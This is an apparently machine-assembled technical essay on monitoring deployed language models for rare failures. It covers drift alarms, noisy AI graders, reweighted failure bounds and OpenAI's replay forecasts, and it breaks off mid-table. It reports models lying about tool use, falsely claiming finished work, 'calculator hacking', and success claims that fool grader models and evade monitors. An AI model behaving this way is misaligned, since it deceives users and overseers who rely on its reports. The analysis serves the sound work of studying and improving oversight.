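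### Correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep some trusted labels and add many cheap ones from a model. At each step they estimate the risk as

η × C + (T − η × C′)

C is the average loss according to the untrusted labels on inputs that have no trusted label. T and C′ are the average losses according to the trusted and untrusted labels, respectively, on inputs that have both. If both sets of inputs are random samples of the same traffic, C and C′ have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the untrusted labels are. The factor η controls how much the estimate relies on the untrusted labels, and the monitor adjusts it using past data.

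Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model answering questions, with one trusted label and 15 less trusted ones per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the true average risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using trusted labels alone. When GPT-4.1 provided the less trusted labels, the alarm came at about step 450. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system that might run for years.

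The savings are modest partly because the estimate can now range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, and a wider range makes the confidence limits looser. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for when the better estimate makes up for this. I applied it to a failure rate of 5.1 in 100,000 and a limit of 3 in 100,000, with 15 cheap labels per trusted one. Even perfect cheap labels would cut the delay only by about half. If the cheap grader wrongly flagged 1 good response in 10,000, the delay would fall by about a seventh. At one false alarm per 100 million prompts, detection would still take millions of trusted labels in both cases.

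### How long rare failures take to show

Suppose the developer has a perfect grader and runs a CUSUM on failures, set for a rise from 1.1 to 5.1 in 100,000. Most responses pass and contain almost no evidence. The average evidence per graded prompt is

0.000051 × ln(5.1/1.1) − 0.00004 = 0.000038

With one false alarm per 100 million prompts, the formula gives a delay of 18.4/0.000038, or about 480,000 graded prompts. That is about 1,000 times the 450 prompts needed when watching the share of tool use. At 10,000 graded prompts a day, the alarm takes 48 days, during which a service with a million prompts a day has about 1,900 extra failures.

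The formula overstates the delay when each prompt adds so little evidence. An exact calculation with the same average run length gives a delay of about 180,000 prompts, or 18 days, which is still more than 500 times the exact delay for topic shares.

However, both calculations assume that the developer knows the original failure rate. After a clean test, they know only that it is probably below 3 in 100,000. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas can't raise an alarm until the lower limit on the new rate passes that bound, even if the developer adds no further tolerance. This takes about three million graded prompts, or ten months, by the simple formula. So a loose bound from a small test also makes it harder to notice when the bound has become false.

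### When the grader makes mistakes

People can't read a million responses a day, but a model could grade them all. If the model made no mistakes, 480,000 prompts would take only half a day.

Now suppose the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 good response in 10,000. It flags about 11.1 responses per 100,000 before tool use grows and 15.1 afterwards, a rise of only 36% even though failures have more than quadrupled. The table uses the simple delay formula throughout.

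| What the developer counts | Rate before | Rate after | Delay in prompts | Delay at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use prompts | 1% | 5% | 450 | 1 hour |
| Failures, perfect grader | 1.1 in 100,000 | 5.1 in 100,000 | 480,000 | 48 days |
| Flags, 1 in 10,000 good responses wrongly flagged | 11.1 in 100,000 | 15.1 in 100,000 | 2.9 million | 285 days |
| Flags, four in five failures missed | 0.2 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 240 days |

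A change in the grader's mistakes can also look like a change in the model. If new prompts are slightly harder to grade and wrong flags rise from 10 to 14 in 100,000, the flagged rate increases by 4 in 100,000, as much as it does when tool use grows.

The usual correction starts from a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Let θ be the true failure rate, a the share of failures that the grader catches and b the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate is then

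p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives (p − b)/(a − b), the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that uncorrected estimates are too high when the true rate is low.

The developer has to know b very precisely to use the correction here. If b is 1 in 10,000, people would have to check about a million good responses to estimate it with a standard error of 1 in 100,000. With that many trusted labels, the developer would hardly need the cheap grader. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead, which would turn a limit of 3 in 100,000 on failures into a limit of about 13 in 100,000 on flags. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, assuming known bounds on those error rates. Both approaches still require the developer to know b to within a few in 100,000.

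General measures of grader quality can fail to reveal this problem. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected estimate scales as 1/J², where J is the grader's quality, a − b, the divisor in the correction. Our grader looks almost perfect by this measure, with a J of 0.9999, yet nine in ten of its flags before the change are wrong.

Wrong flags are simpler to fix, because people can check every flag. At a million graded responses a day, they would have about 150 flags to check, and removing the mistakes brings the delay back to half a day. The reviewers should also record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied safety software for self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They found that records without the type of failure can lead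 to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Missed failures are a more serious problem, because nobody reviews a response that the grader has passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model that graded conversations with transaction agents in a live service and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a flagged rate of zero from such a grader can't bound the true rate without independent human checks. The share of failures a grader misses may also change with traffic. If our grader caught every failure at launch but only one in five after tool use grew, flagged failures would go from 1.1 to 1.0 in 100,000, and the monitor would show a slight improvement.

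This could easily happen with tool use, because the model may report that it moved the files when it deleted them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim success after failing, and finds that such claims sway models used as graders. When the strongest grader flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 13% of the false successes, barely more than random selection would. The developer should therefore compare the files before and after the run instead of asking a grader to judge the conversation.

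### Grading suspicious traffic more heavily

The developer can find more failures with the same number of grades by concentrating on prompts that are likely to cause them. To keep the estimate unbiased, they record the probability π with which they chose each prompt, and count a failure on that prompt as 1/π failures.

Suppose the service receives a million prompts a day, and the developer grades 10% of tool-use prompts and 0.5% of the rest. This takes about 6,000 grades a day at first and 10,000 after tool use grows. Grading 10,000 prompts a day uniformly would cover 1% of tool-use prompts, so the developer sees ten times as many tool-use failures as with uniform grading, and the delay falls from 48 days to about five.

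The disadvantage is that failures elsewhere become harder to measure. Each of those failures now counts as 200, so a single failure on a poetry question adds 20 in 100,000 to that day's estimate. The developer also has to suspect tool use in advance, and our developer had no reason to after the clean test. If they suspect it, counting tool-use prompts would raise an alarm within about an hour. The extra grading is still useful because it shows whether failures have risen as well.

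A trained detector can pick out suspicious cases when the developer doesn't know which topic to suspect. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a small detector that flagged 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, about seven times as many as random selection. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a grader model. But it learned from known failures, and nobody knows whether it would do as well on failures as rare as one in 100,000 or on new kinds of traffic.

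The developer must keep sampling the traffic that looks safe. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) offers a good design for this, used to find pregnant women in police reports of car crashes. A keyword screen flags a fraction of a percent of the reports. A model answers detailed questions about every flagged report, and people audit its answers. A large random sample of the unflagged reports shows what the screen missed. The study corrects for the model's errors only among the flagged reports, because positive cases are too rare in the whole collection for the correction to be reliable.

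*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, which samples risky content more heavily and reweights the results. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the average rate of a type of violation. Our developer needs far less sensitivity than that, but the study doesn't report how common the violations are, so it doesn't show that the method works at a rate of one in 100,000.

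### Watching for something more common

The developer can also count an event that often comes before the failure. If the failure is deleting a file the user wanted, the developer could count every deletion the model makes without asking first. If these deletions are 100 times as common as the failure and rise in the same proportion, the delay drops to about 4,800 prompts, or half a day at 10,000 prompts a day. Software can find such deletions in the logs, so the grader's mistakes also matter less.

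*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes sequential alarms for properties such as hallucination rates and refusals, which may be much more common than the failure whose rate is being bounded. A developer who uses a more common event to detect increases in failures has to assume that the ratio between the two stays the same. For example, suppose the alarm tracks unconfirmed deletions. If the company introduces a recycle bin, these deletions will continue but do less harm, so the alarm may be false. If the model starts overwriting files instead of deleting them, failures can rise while the number of deletions stays the same.

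Another approach is to estimate how likely the model is to fail on each prompt, even if it didn't fail this time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from a different model, ideally one that produces harmful outputs more often, and weights each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The average over the weighted responses is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability on that prompt.

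This could greatly reduce the number of prompts needed if failures are a matter of chance. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on every tool-use prompt. A sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 50 tool-use prompts after the change, and good estimates of their risk would reveal the increase even if none of them failed. But if one tool-use prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do, the developer still has to find that prompt, and the method barely reduces the number needed. Repeated testing suggests that failures are concentrated in a small subset of prompts, so the actual reduction may be much smaller. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tries to find such prompts with less testing, using the results of a few runs and similarities between prompts to decide which ones to test further. In either case, the developer has to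 be able to rerun users' prompts with copies of the same files and tools.

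## Recalculating the bound for the new mix of prompts

A developer with topic labels can calculate a new bound for current traffic before anyone runs another test. The calculation uses the number of prompts of each topic that the model handled without failing in the original test, and how common monitoring shows each topic to be now. This is useful because measuring drift doesn't show how often the model fails, and counting failures is slow when they are rare.

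### Operational profiles

The idea comes from software reliability engineering. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) describes an operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. He uses it to divide development and testing effort among the system's functions. For a language model, the profile is the list of topic shares.

To show how much the profile matters, Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. But those intervals depend on how IBM's customers used the products, and a customer who used them differently could encounter one of the 5,000-year faults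 every week.

A new profile therefore requires a new calculation, but not necessarily new tests. In an example from Wiesbrock (2026), *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by reweighting their results, without collecting new images.

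### The bound after a clean test

If a test found no failures, reweighting the observed failure rates for the new mix of prompts still gives an estimate of zero. The developer has to reweight the upper bounds instead, which are the highest failure rates the test could not rule out for each type of prompt.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solved this problem for emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. Engineers at the British power station Sizewell B ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The usual calculation requires each type of emergency to be as common in the test as in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound from the same tests for when the proportions differ.

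Suppose the developer tested n₁ prompts of the first topic, n₂ of the second and so on, with no failures. If the topics' failure rates are f₁ to f_K, a clean test has probability

(1 − f₁)^n₁ × … × (1 − f_K)^n_K

As with the rule of three, we keep every set of failure rates for which this is at least 5%. For small rates, that means

n₁f₁ + … + n_K f_K ≤ 3

The left side is the number of failures the test should have produced on average, so a clean test leaves room for up to three expected failures, spread over the topics in any way. With new shares s′, the failure rate is s′₁f₁ + … + s′_K f_K. One expected test failure in topic k corresponds to a failure rate of 1/n_k, and adds s′_k/n_k to the overall rate. The worst case puts all three in the topic where that ratio is largest. Hence

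new bound = 3 × the largest value of s′/n

| Kind of prompt | Test prompts | Share at test | Share ÷ test prompts | Share after launch | Share ÷ test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5 in 100,000 |
| All others | 99,000 | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.96 in 100,000 |
| Bound | | | 3 in 100,000 | | 15 in 100,000 |

When tool use grows from 1% to 5% of traffic, the bound rises from 3 to 15 in 100,000, which is above the actual failure rate of 5.1.

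The 95% confidence covers every possible mix at once because it applies to the topics' failure rates, not to their shares. The developer can therefore recalculate the bound every day without the build-up of errors that makes a daily 5% drift test fail.

### Why thin coverage drives the result

Bishop and Povyakalo describe the change as a loss of relevant tests. A clean test of 20,000 prompts would give the same bound, 15 in 100,000. All 1,000 tool-use prompts and 19,000 of the others make up a set of that size that matches the new mix. The remaining 80,000 tests don't lower the bound, because the developer has no more tool-use prompts to pair with them.

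The bound rose because 1,000 tool-use prompts were too few for a topic with 5% of traffic. If the original test had included 5,000 of them, the bound would have stayed at about 3 in 100,000. When a topic with 41,000 test prompts grows by the same four points, from 41% to 45% of traffic, the bound rises only to 3.3 in 100,000.

The bound is therefore most sensitive to how often rare topics occur. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of an emergency that engineers expect once in a million demands but that could occur once in 10,000. The bound could then be about 100 times too low.

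Like MMD and PSI, the calculation can't show which topics are risky, because the test found no failures in any of them. The same growth in poetry questions would also have raised the bound to 15 in 100,000. A high recalculated bound means the developer lacks evidence, and nothing may be wrong. For a sample drawn in proportion to traffic, a change in mix can never lower the bound. If tool use disappeared, almost all failures would too, but the bound would still be 3 in 99,000.

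### A Bayesian version

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, propose a similar calculation for self-driving cars. After n clean tests in a topic, they estimate its failure rate as 1/(n + 2). This is the average under a prior that treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They weight the estimates by current shares, which the whole fleet of cars helps to measure, and add them up. (They also multiply by the likelihood and severity of each hazard, such as a burst tyre.)

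In our example, the estimate rises from 2 to about 6 in 100,000. That is close to the actual rate, but it is an average that depends on the prior, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo give an upper limit at a stated confidence. The estimate also depends on the number of topics. In a proportional test of 100,000 prompts, each topic adds about 1 in 100,000 to the estimate, so splitting the same traffic into 20 topics would give 20 in 100,000 before anything had changed. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound would still be 3 in 100,000.

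Haensel and colleagues recalculate the risk as the profile changes, and propose that the developer either add tests only when the risk exceeds a limit, add a fixed number in every cycle, or do both. They simulated a fleet moving between two cities with different street layouts, using 200 classes of driving conditions. While the fleet stayed in the first city, keeping the risk below the limit took hardly any extra tests. It took many more as the second city's traffic came to dominate, and fewer again once the mix settled. They tracked the calculated risk but didn't compare it with how often cars crashed.

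Bishop and Povyakalo's method for dividing up tests is useful even to a developer who prefers the other bound. For a fixed number of tests, their estimate is lowest when each topic gets tests roughly in proportion to the square root of its share of deployment prompts. Tool use would then get about 9,100 of the 100,000 test prompts instead of 1,000. If all 100,000 passed, their bound would be 3.3 in 100,000 at launch and 3.1 after tool use grew to 5%. The bound would start slightly higher than with 1,000 tool-use prompts, but it would not rise to 15. The developer only has to list tool use as a topic and doesn't need to suspect that it is risky. In fact, 9,100 tool-use prompts would produce about nine failures, so the developer would almost certainly discover the problem before launch.

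### Testing only where the evidence is thin

If tool use has already grown, the developer needs 5,000 failure-free tool-use tests, 4,000 more than it has, to bring the bound back to 3 in 100,000. Bishop and Povyakalo's general rule is that the number of extra tests equals the original total times the rise in that type of prompt's share, here 100,000 × 0.04.

The model fails on one tool-use prompt in 1,000, so a test of 4,000 such prompts should find about four failures and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. A general retest with 4,000 prompts from current traffic would include only about 200 tool-use prompts. It would find 0.2 tool-use failures on average, and none 82% of the time. The developer would have to test 80,000 prompts from current traffic to include about 4,000 that involve tool use.

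The formula for tests without failures no longer applies once a failure appears. That doesn't matter for reactor protection, where engineers correct the software after any failure and restart the test. A developer who wants a bound for the model as it is can calculate a 97.5% upper limit for each kind of prompt, weight the two limits by the new shares and add them. With four failures in 5,000 tool-use tests, this gives about 14 in 100,000, barely lower than before. But the developer now has four failures to investigate and has learned that tool use alone contributes an estimated 4 in 100,000, which is more than the old bound for all failures together.

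The developer must reweight these results, like those from the extra grading of suspicious traffic, before using them to estimate the overall failure rate. Otherwise, four failures in 4,000 prompts would overstate that rate about twentyfold.

Testers can also run the extra tests before launch. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, one of which has only six tests. The bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but if that class's share of demands rises by ten percentage points, their formula gives 51 in 1,000. (The exact answer is 40 in 1,000, because the formula is too cautious when a class has so few tests.) Adding 300 tests to the small class keeps the bound to about 2.3 in 1,000 at worst, whichever class rises by ten points. Adding 300 tests to every class, which is 50% more tests in total, preserves the original bound in all these cases.

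### Weighting individual prompts

Topics describe prompts only roughly. A developer can instead weight each test prompt by its density ratio, which a classifier can estimate from the embeddings. Let w be a prompt's weight, and let z be 1 if the model failed on it and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate for current traffic is

(w₁z₁ + … + w_N z_N)/N

Statisticians call this importance weighting. If the weights are correct and the test sample includes every kind of prompt in current traffic, the estimate is unbiased. In our example, each tool-use prompt has a weight of 5 and every other prompt has 0.96. If the only failure in the test were on a tool-use prompt, the estimated failure rate would be 5 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 without weights.

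Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because a few prompts have a large influence on it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is N. If a topic with 100 of the 100,000 test prompts grew to half of all traffic, those prompts would each have a weight of about 500, and the effective sample size would fall to about 400.

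After a clean test, putting the effective sample size into the rule of three can give a bound that is too low. In the tool-use example, the effective sample size is about 86,000, which gives a bound of 3.5 in 100,000, below the actual failure rate of 5.1 in 100,000. With topic weights, the calculation is the same as one that Ehrenberger proposed in 2013 for software with a new profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo show that it can be far too optimistic. For their small class with six tests, it gives about 2 in 1,000 instead of 40 in 1,000. The effective sample size reflects the noise well when failures are unrelated to the weights, but in the tool-use example nearly all failures occur among the prompts with the largest weights. Multiplying the old bound by the largest weight is safe, and again gives 15 in 100,000.

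With embeddings, the largest weight is hard to estimate. A classifier may give a single odd prompt a weight of 1,000 because its training data contained nothing similar. Many people cap the weights to make the estimate steadier, but a cap reduces the influence of the prompts whose share of traffic has grown most. Weighting also provides no evidence about kinds of prompts that are missing from the test sample. The average weight is a partial check for such gaps. If 5% of traffic resembles nothing in the test sample, correct weights average about 0.95 instead of 1.

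### Changes within a topic

Drift within a broad topic can change the topic's failure rate, which could make the recalculated bound wrong. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) adjusted a bound according to how often each segment of a program's code ran, and had to assume that no such change happened within a segment.

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 tool-use tests asked the model to read files and 50 asked it to delete them. After launch, half of all tool-use prompts ask for deletions. The bound of 15 in 100,000 does not reflect this change. If deletion is counted as a separate topic, it makes up 2.5% of traffic and has only 50 tests, so the bound is 150 in 100,000.

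Labelling errors can cause the same problem. With the imperfect labelling model described earlier, the test sample would seem to contain 2,880 tool-use prompts, most of which would actually be about something else, and the recalculated bound would be only 6.7 in 100,000.

Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each one, but admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. Splitting a topic also leaves fewer tests in each part, which can raise the bound but never lower it. With enough splitting, every topic has too few tests to support a useful bound.

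Retesting with current prompts avoids part of this difficulty, because extra tool-use prompts drawn at random from recent traffic will contain deletions in today's proportion. A developer who no longer trusts the original 1,000 prompts can leave them out and test 5,000 new ones.

### New kinds of use

For a topic with no tests in the original sample, the formula divides by zero, so the only limit on the topic's failure rate is 100%. Bishop and Povyakalo's method therefore adds the topic's whole share of traffic to the bound. A new use with 0.1% of traffic would add 100 in 100,000, more than 30 times the original bound.

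The developer can assume a lower default failure rate for a topic with no tests. Haensel and colleagues' formula implies a default of one half, which would add 50 in 100,000. If experience with earlier features suggests that a new use fails at most once in 100 prompts, a default of 1 in 100 would add only 1 in 100,000. But that default is an assumption, and the average of the tested topics would be a poor basis for it when failure rates differ as widely as in our example.

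A default is most useful as a temporary measure, because a small topic needs few tests. If the new use makes up 0.1% of traffic, 100 tests with no failures are enough to cover it as thoroughly, relative to its traffic, as the rest of the sample. At 1% of traffic, the developer would need 1,000.

### Uncertain shares

The shares themselves are estimates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights failure rates by an operational profile but, lacking real usage data, sets the weights from the sizes of benchmark datasets. It leaves deriving profiles from real use to future work.

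*More Agents, More Reliable?* replaces each topic's share of the prompts with a range. If m of M logged prompts belong to a topic, the range runs from m/(M + c) to (m + c)/(M + c), where c is the weight given to prior beliefs. For 50 tool-use prompts in a log of 1,000, with c set to 2, the range is 5.0% to 5.2%. This range accounts for different prior beliefs but not for sampling error in the log. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which does account for sampling error, would run from about 3.7% to 6.5%.

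A safer method is to use an upper limit on the share in the formula. With the same log, the one-sided 95% limit is about 6.3%, which raises the bound from 15 to 19 in 100,000. Since either limit could be wrong, the combined confidence is only 90%. Labelling more prompts reduces the uncertainty quickly. With 100,000 labels, the upper limit on the share is 5.1% and the bound is 15.3 in 100,000.

Even if the developer knew today's shares exactly, next month's would still be uncertain. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2013) describes how to choose which parts of a program to test when the tester knows only a range for each part's future use, by planning for the worst usage profile within those ranges. The model assumes that the tester knows how many defects each part contains, which nobody knows for a language model, but planning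 for the worst profile doesn't depend on that assumption. If tool use could reach 8% before the next review, the developer can test 8,000 tool-use prompts now instead of 5,000.

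## Do changes in prompts change failure rates?

Whether a developer should re-evaluate after a drift alarm or wait for failures depends partly on how much the failure rate changes when prompts change in ordinary ways.

The ideal study would run one fixed model on prompts from two periods, then compare the failure rates and measure the distance between the two sets of prompts. Nobody seems to have published this for rare failures. OpenAI has compared failure rates on older and newer conversations but didn't report a drift score. Seegmiller and Preum measured drift scores but compared the quality of answers instead of counting failures.

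### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The largest body of evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the others involve dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work.

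After each release, the researchers graded replies from live traffic in the same way and compared the rates with their forecasts. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a failure with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

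Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories. But the model and the prompts both changed, so these figures alone don't show the effect of prompts. In at least one category, the model seems to have caused nearly all of the change. GPT-5.2 lied about its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 207. In a replay of the old GPT-5.2 conversations, GPT-5.4 did so in 198 of every 100,000 replies. If the replay was accurate for this category, monitoring only the prompts would have missed a threefold increase in these failures.

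### Separating changed prompts from unfaithful replay

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay differs from the live service. For example, a web search during the replay may return different pages. To separate these causes, the researchers compared three failure rates for GPT-5.4:

- A is the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's conversations in the replay system. This is the forecast.
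- B is the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to its own later conversations in the replay system.
- C is the rate in live traffic.

The total error is then

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

A and B use the same model and replay system, so B/A measures the effect of the changed conversations. B and C use conversations from the same deployment, so C/B measures how far the replay departs from the live service. The two errors can cancel. If the new conversations double the failure rate and the replay system produces twice as many failures as the live service, the forecast will match the live failure rate.

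Changes in conversations alone would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. The largest total error was 21-fold, for a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 in 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2 in 100,000. Even if the new conversations had raised the rate by the full 2.5 times, the replay system would have to account for a further factor of about eight. The researchers suspect that most of the replay error arose because they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they say they have since corrected.

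This is the best available evidence that ordinary drift has a limited effect on failure rates. Still, a factor of 2.5 can make a bound false. In the tool-use example, it would raise the failure rate from 1.1 to about 2.8 in 100,000, just within the bound of 3 in 100,000. The bound is that far above 1.1 only because a test with no failures gives a loose estimate. If a test finds four failures, the 95% bound is about 2.3 times the observed rate, so a 2.5-fold increase from the observed rate would exceed the bound.

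The study also covers a short period. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March, so they are at most 15 weeks apart. A developer may rely on a bound for longer than that, which would give prompts more time to change.

Chance can distort the results for the rarest failures. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 in 100,000, which is two or three failures in the roughly 200,000 conversations available from GPT-5.2. With counts this small, chance can easily produce a ratio of 2.5 when the failure rate hasn't changed, or hide a real difference. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

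The model may also account for part of the factor of 2.5. Each conversation includes the model's earlier replies, which GPT-5.2 wrote in the older set and GPT-5.4 wrote in the newer one. If GPT-5.4 tends to steer conversations towards riskier subjects, B/A will rise even if users behave as before.

Finally, the researchers left out business customers, programs that use the API, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. Much of the heaviest tool use probably happens in these excluded uses, so the result is weak evidence about a shift like the one in the tool-use example.

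### Weekly changes under the same model

The researchers also looked at how much failure rates varied from week to week while the same model was live. The median weekly variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Changes between models were larger only above the 75th percentile.

This could mean that traffic affects failure rates more than the replay results imply, but the study doesn't separate the effect of traffic from the effects of other changes OpenAI made during these periods. OpenAI changed the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions it adds to each conversation, and made other adjustments. A new instruction can change how often a model fails even if users send the same messages as before.

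Random variation probably contributes too. OpenAI used about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations spread over 14 weeks. If the weekly rates came from this sample, each week had about 14,000 conversations. GPT-5 gave unsafe responses about self-harm 5.6 times in 100,000, so an average week would contain less than one such response. A week with two would look like a sharp rise.

The replay comparison is therefore better evidence about prompts, because it keeps the model and the surrounding software fixed. A developer could do the same for a single deployment by replaying prompts from two different weeks through the same model with the same system prompt. Any difference in failure rates beyond chance would come from the prompts. The researchers suggest that their forecasts would probably have been more accurate if they had used only the most recent traffic instead of a wider window.

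### Replaying conversations from 2023 and 2024

If a few months of drift can change some failure rates by a factor of 2.5, much older prompts should give worse forecasts. OpenAI tested this by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. People had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from the old conversations correctly identified which of two models would fail more often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

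The extra error is surprisingly small for prompts that old. It also reflects more than the prompts' age, since people who used a free public website may differ from ChatGPT's users. The ratio of 2.44 to 1.75 doesn't measure how much failure rates changed between 2023 and 2026, because both averages include replay errors, which can cancel the effect of changed prompts.

Old prompts can even reveal new failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with that model, about as often on WildChat conversations as in live use, even though the conversations had changed a lot.

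Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat through five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the live rate. This overall figure hides much larger errors in six categories that they associate with agentic use, where a model carries out tasks over several steps, often with tools. The six are misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll say that "raw multiplicative errors" were about 37 times larger in these categories than in the rest.

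That figure is hard to interpret because they don't define the term. They also give a mean error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. An error factor can't be below 1, so if errors in the six averaged 37 times those in the other two, the mean across all eight would be at least 28. The two figures must therefore use different measures. Errors in the six categories were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events. The direction of the result is credible, but a developer shouldn't use 37 as an estimate of how far failure rates can move.

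#### Why the published averages differ

The mean error for misalignment categories is smaller in the main study than in the post by Sheahan and Carroll. Both include a repeat of the test that hides the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), because outside auditors usually can't see it.

| | Main study | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
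| Categories in total | 20 | 19 |
| Mean misalignment error, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Mean misalignment error, grader doesn't see it | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models. The categories also differ slightly. For example, only the main study includes cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested.

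If both sources took simple averages over models and the change in categories made little difference, the mean error for o3 and GPT-5 would have to be about 5.3-fold to raise the average from 2.5 to 3.6. These are the two oldest models in the comparison, so their users' prompts should be closest in time to WildChat. If the age of the prompts were the main problem, these two models should have smaller errors than the others. The replay system or the grader may have worked less well for them, but neither source gives enough detail to tell.

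#### New tools

Sheahan and Carroll think WildChat predicts agentic failures poorly because it contains so little agentic work. In about two thirds of the conversations they sampled, the user wrote at most two messages. Reweighting cannot make short chats resemble a task with hundreds of tool calls.

The main study, which uses more recent data, similarly warns that its results aren't evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model can do. If a company connects a model to its customers' email in June, conversations from May contain no requests to delete messages through that connection. A change like this could easily start a rise in tool use from 1% to 5% of traffic.

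Replay can work for such tasks. The researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in live use. The researchers don't report how much these rates would change with different users or tasks, which a developer would need to know to judge drift in tool use.

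### How well drift scores predict worse answers

Large changes in conversations had little effect on some of OpenAI's categories and apparently a large effect on others. A drift monitor would still be useful if higher drift scores generally meant more harm. Seegmiller and Preum ran the most extensive test of this, using WildChat to build 192 settings in which a model trained on one set of prompts had to answer a different set.

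Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned 81 models from three base models and tested them on new prompts. These prompts came from a later period in 64 settings, a different group of users in 56, and a different region in 72. The user groups depended on when people first used the service and how many prompts they sent per day. The study compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the new ones. In each setting, GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to each of 100 new prompts. The table gives averages over the three base models, and a lower MAUVE score means more drift.

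| Source of the new prompts | MAUVE | Losses to the oracle | Wins | Ties |
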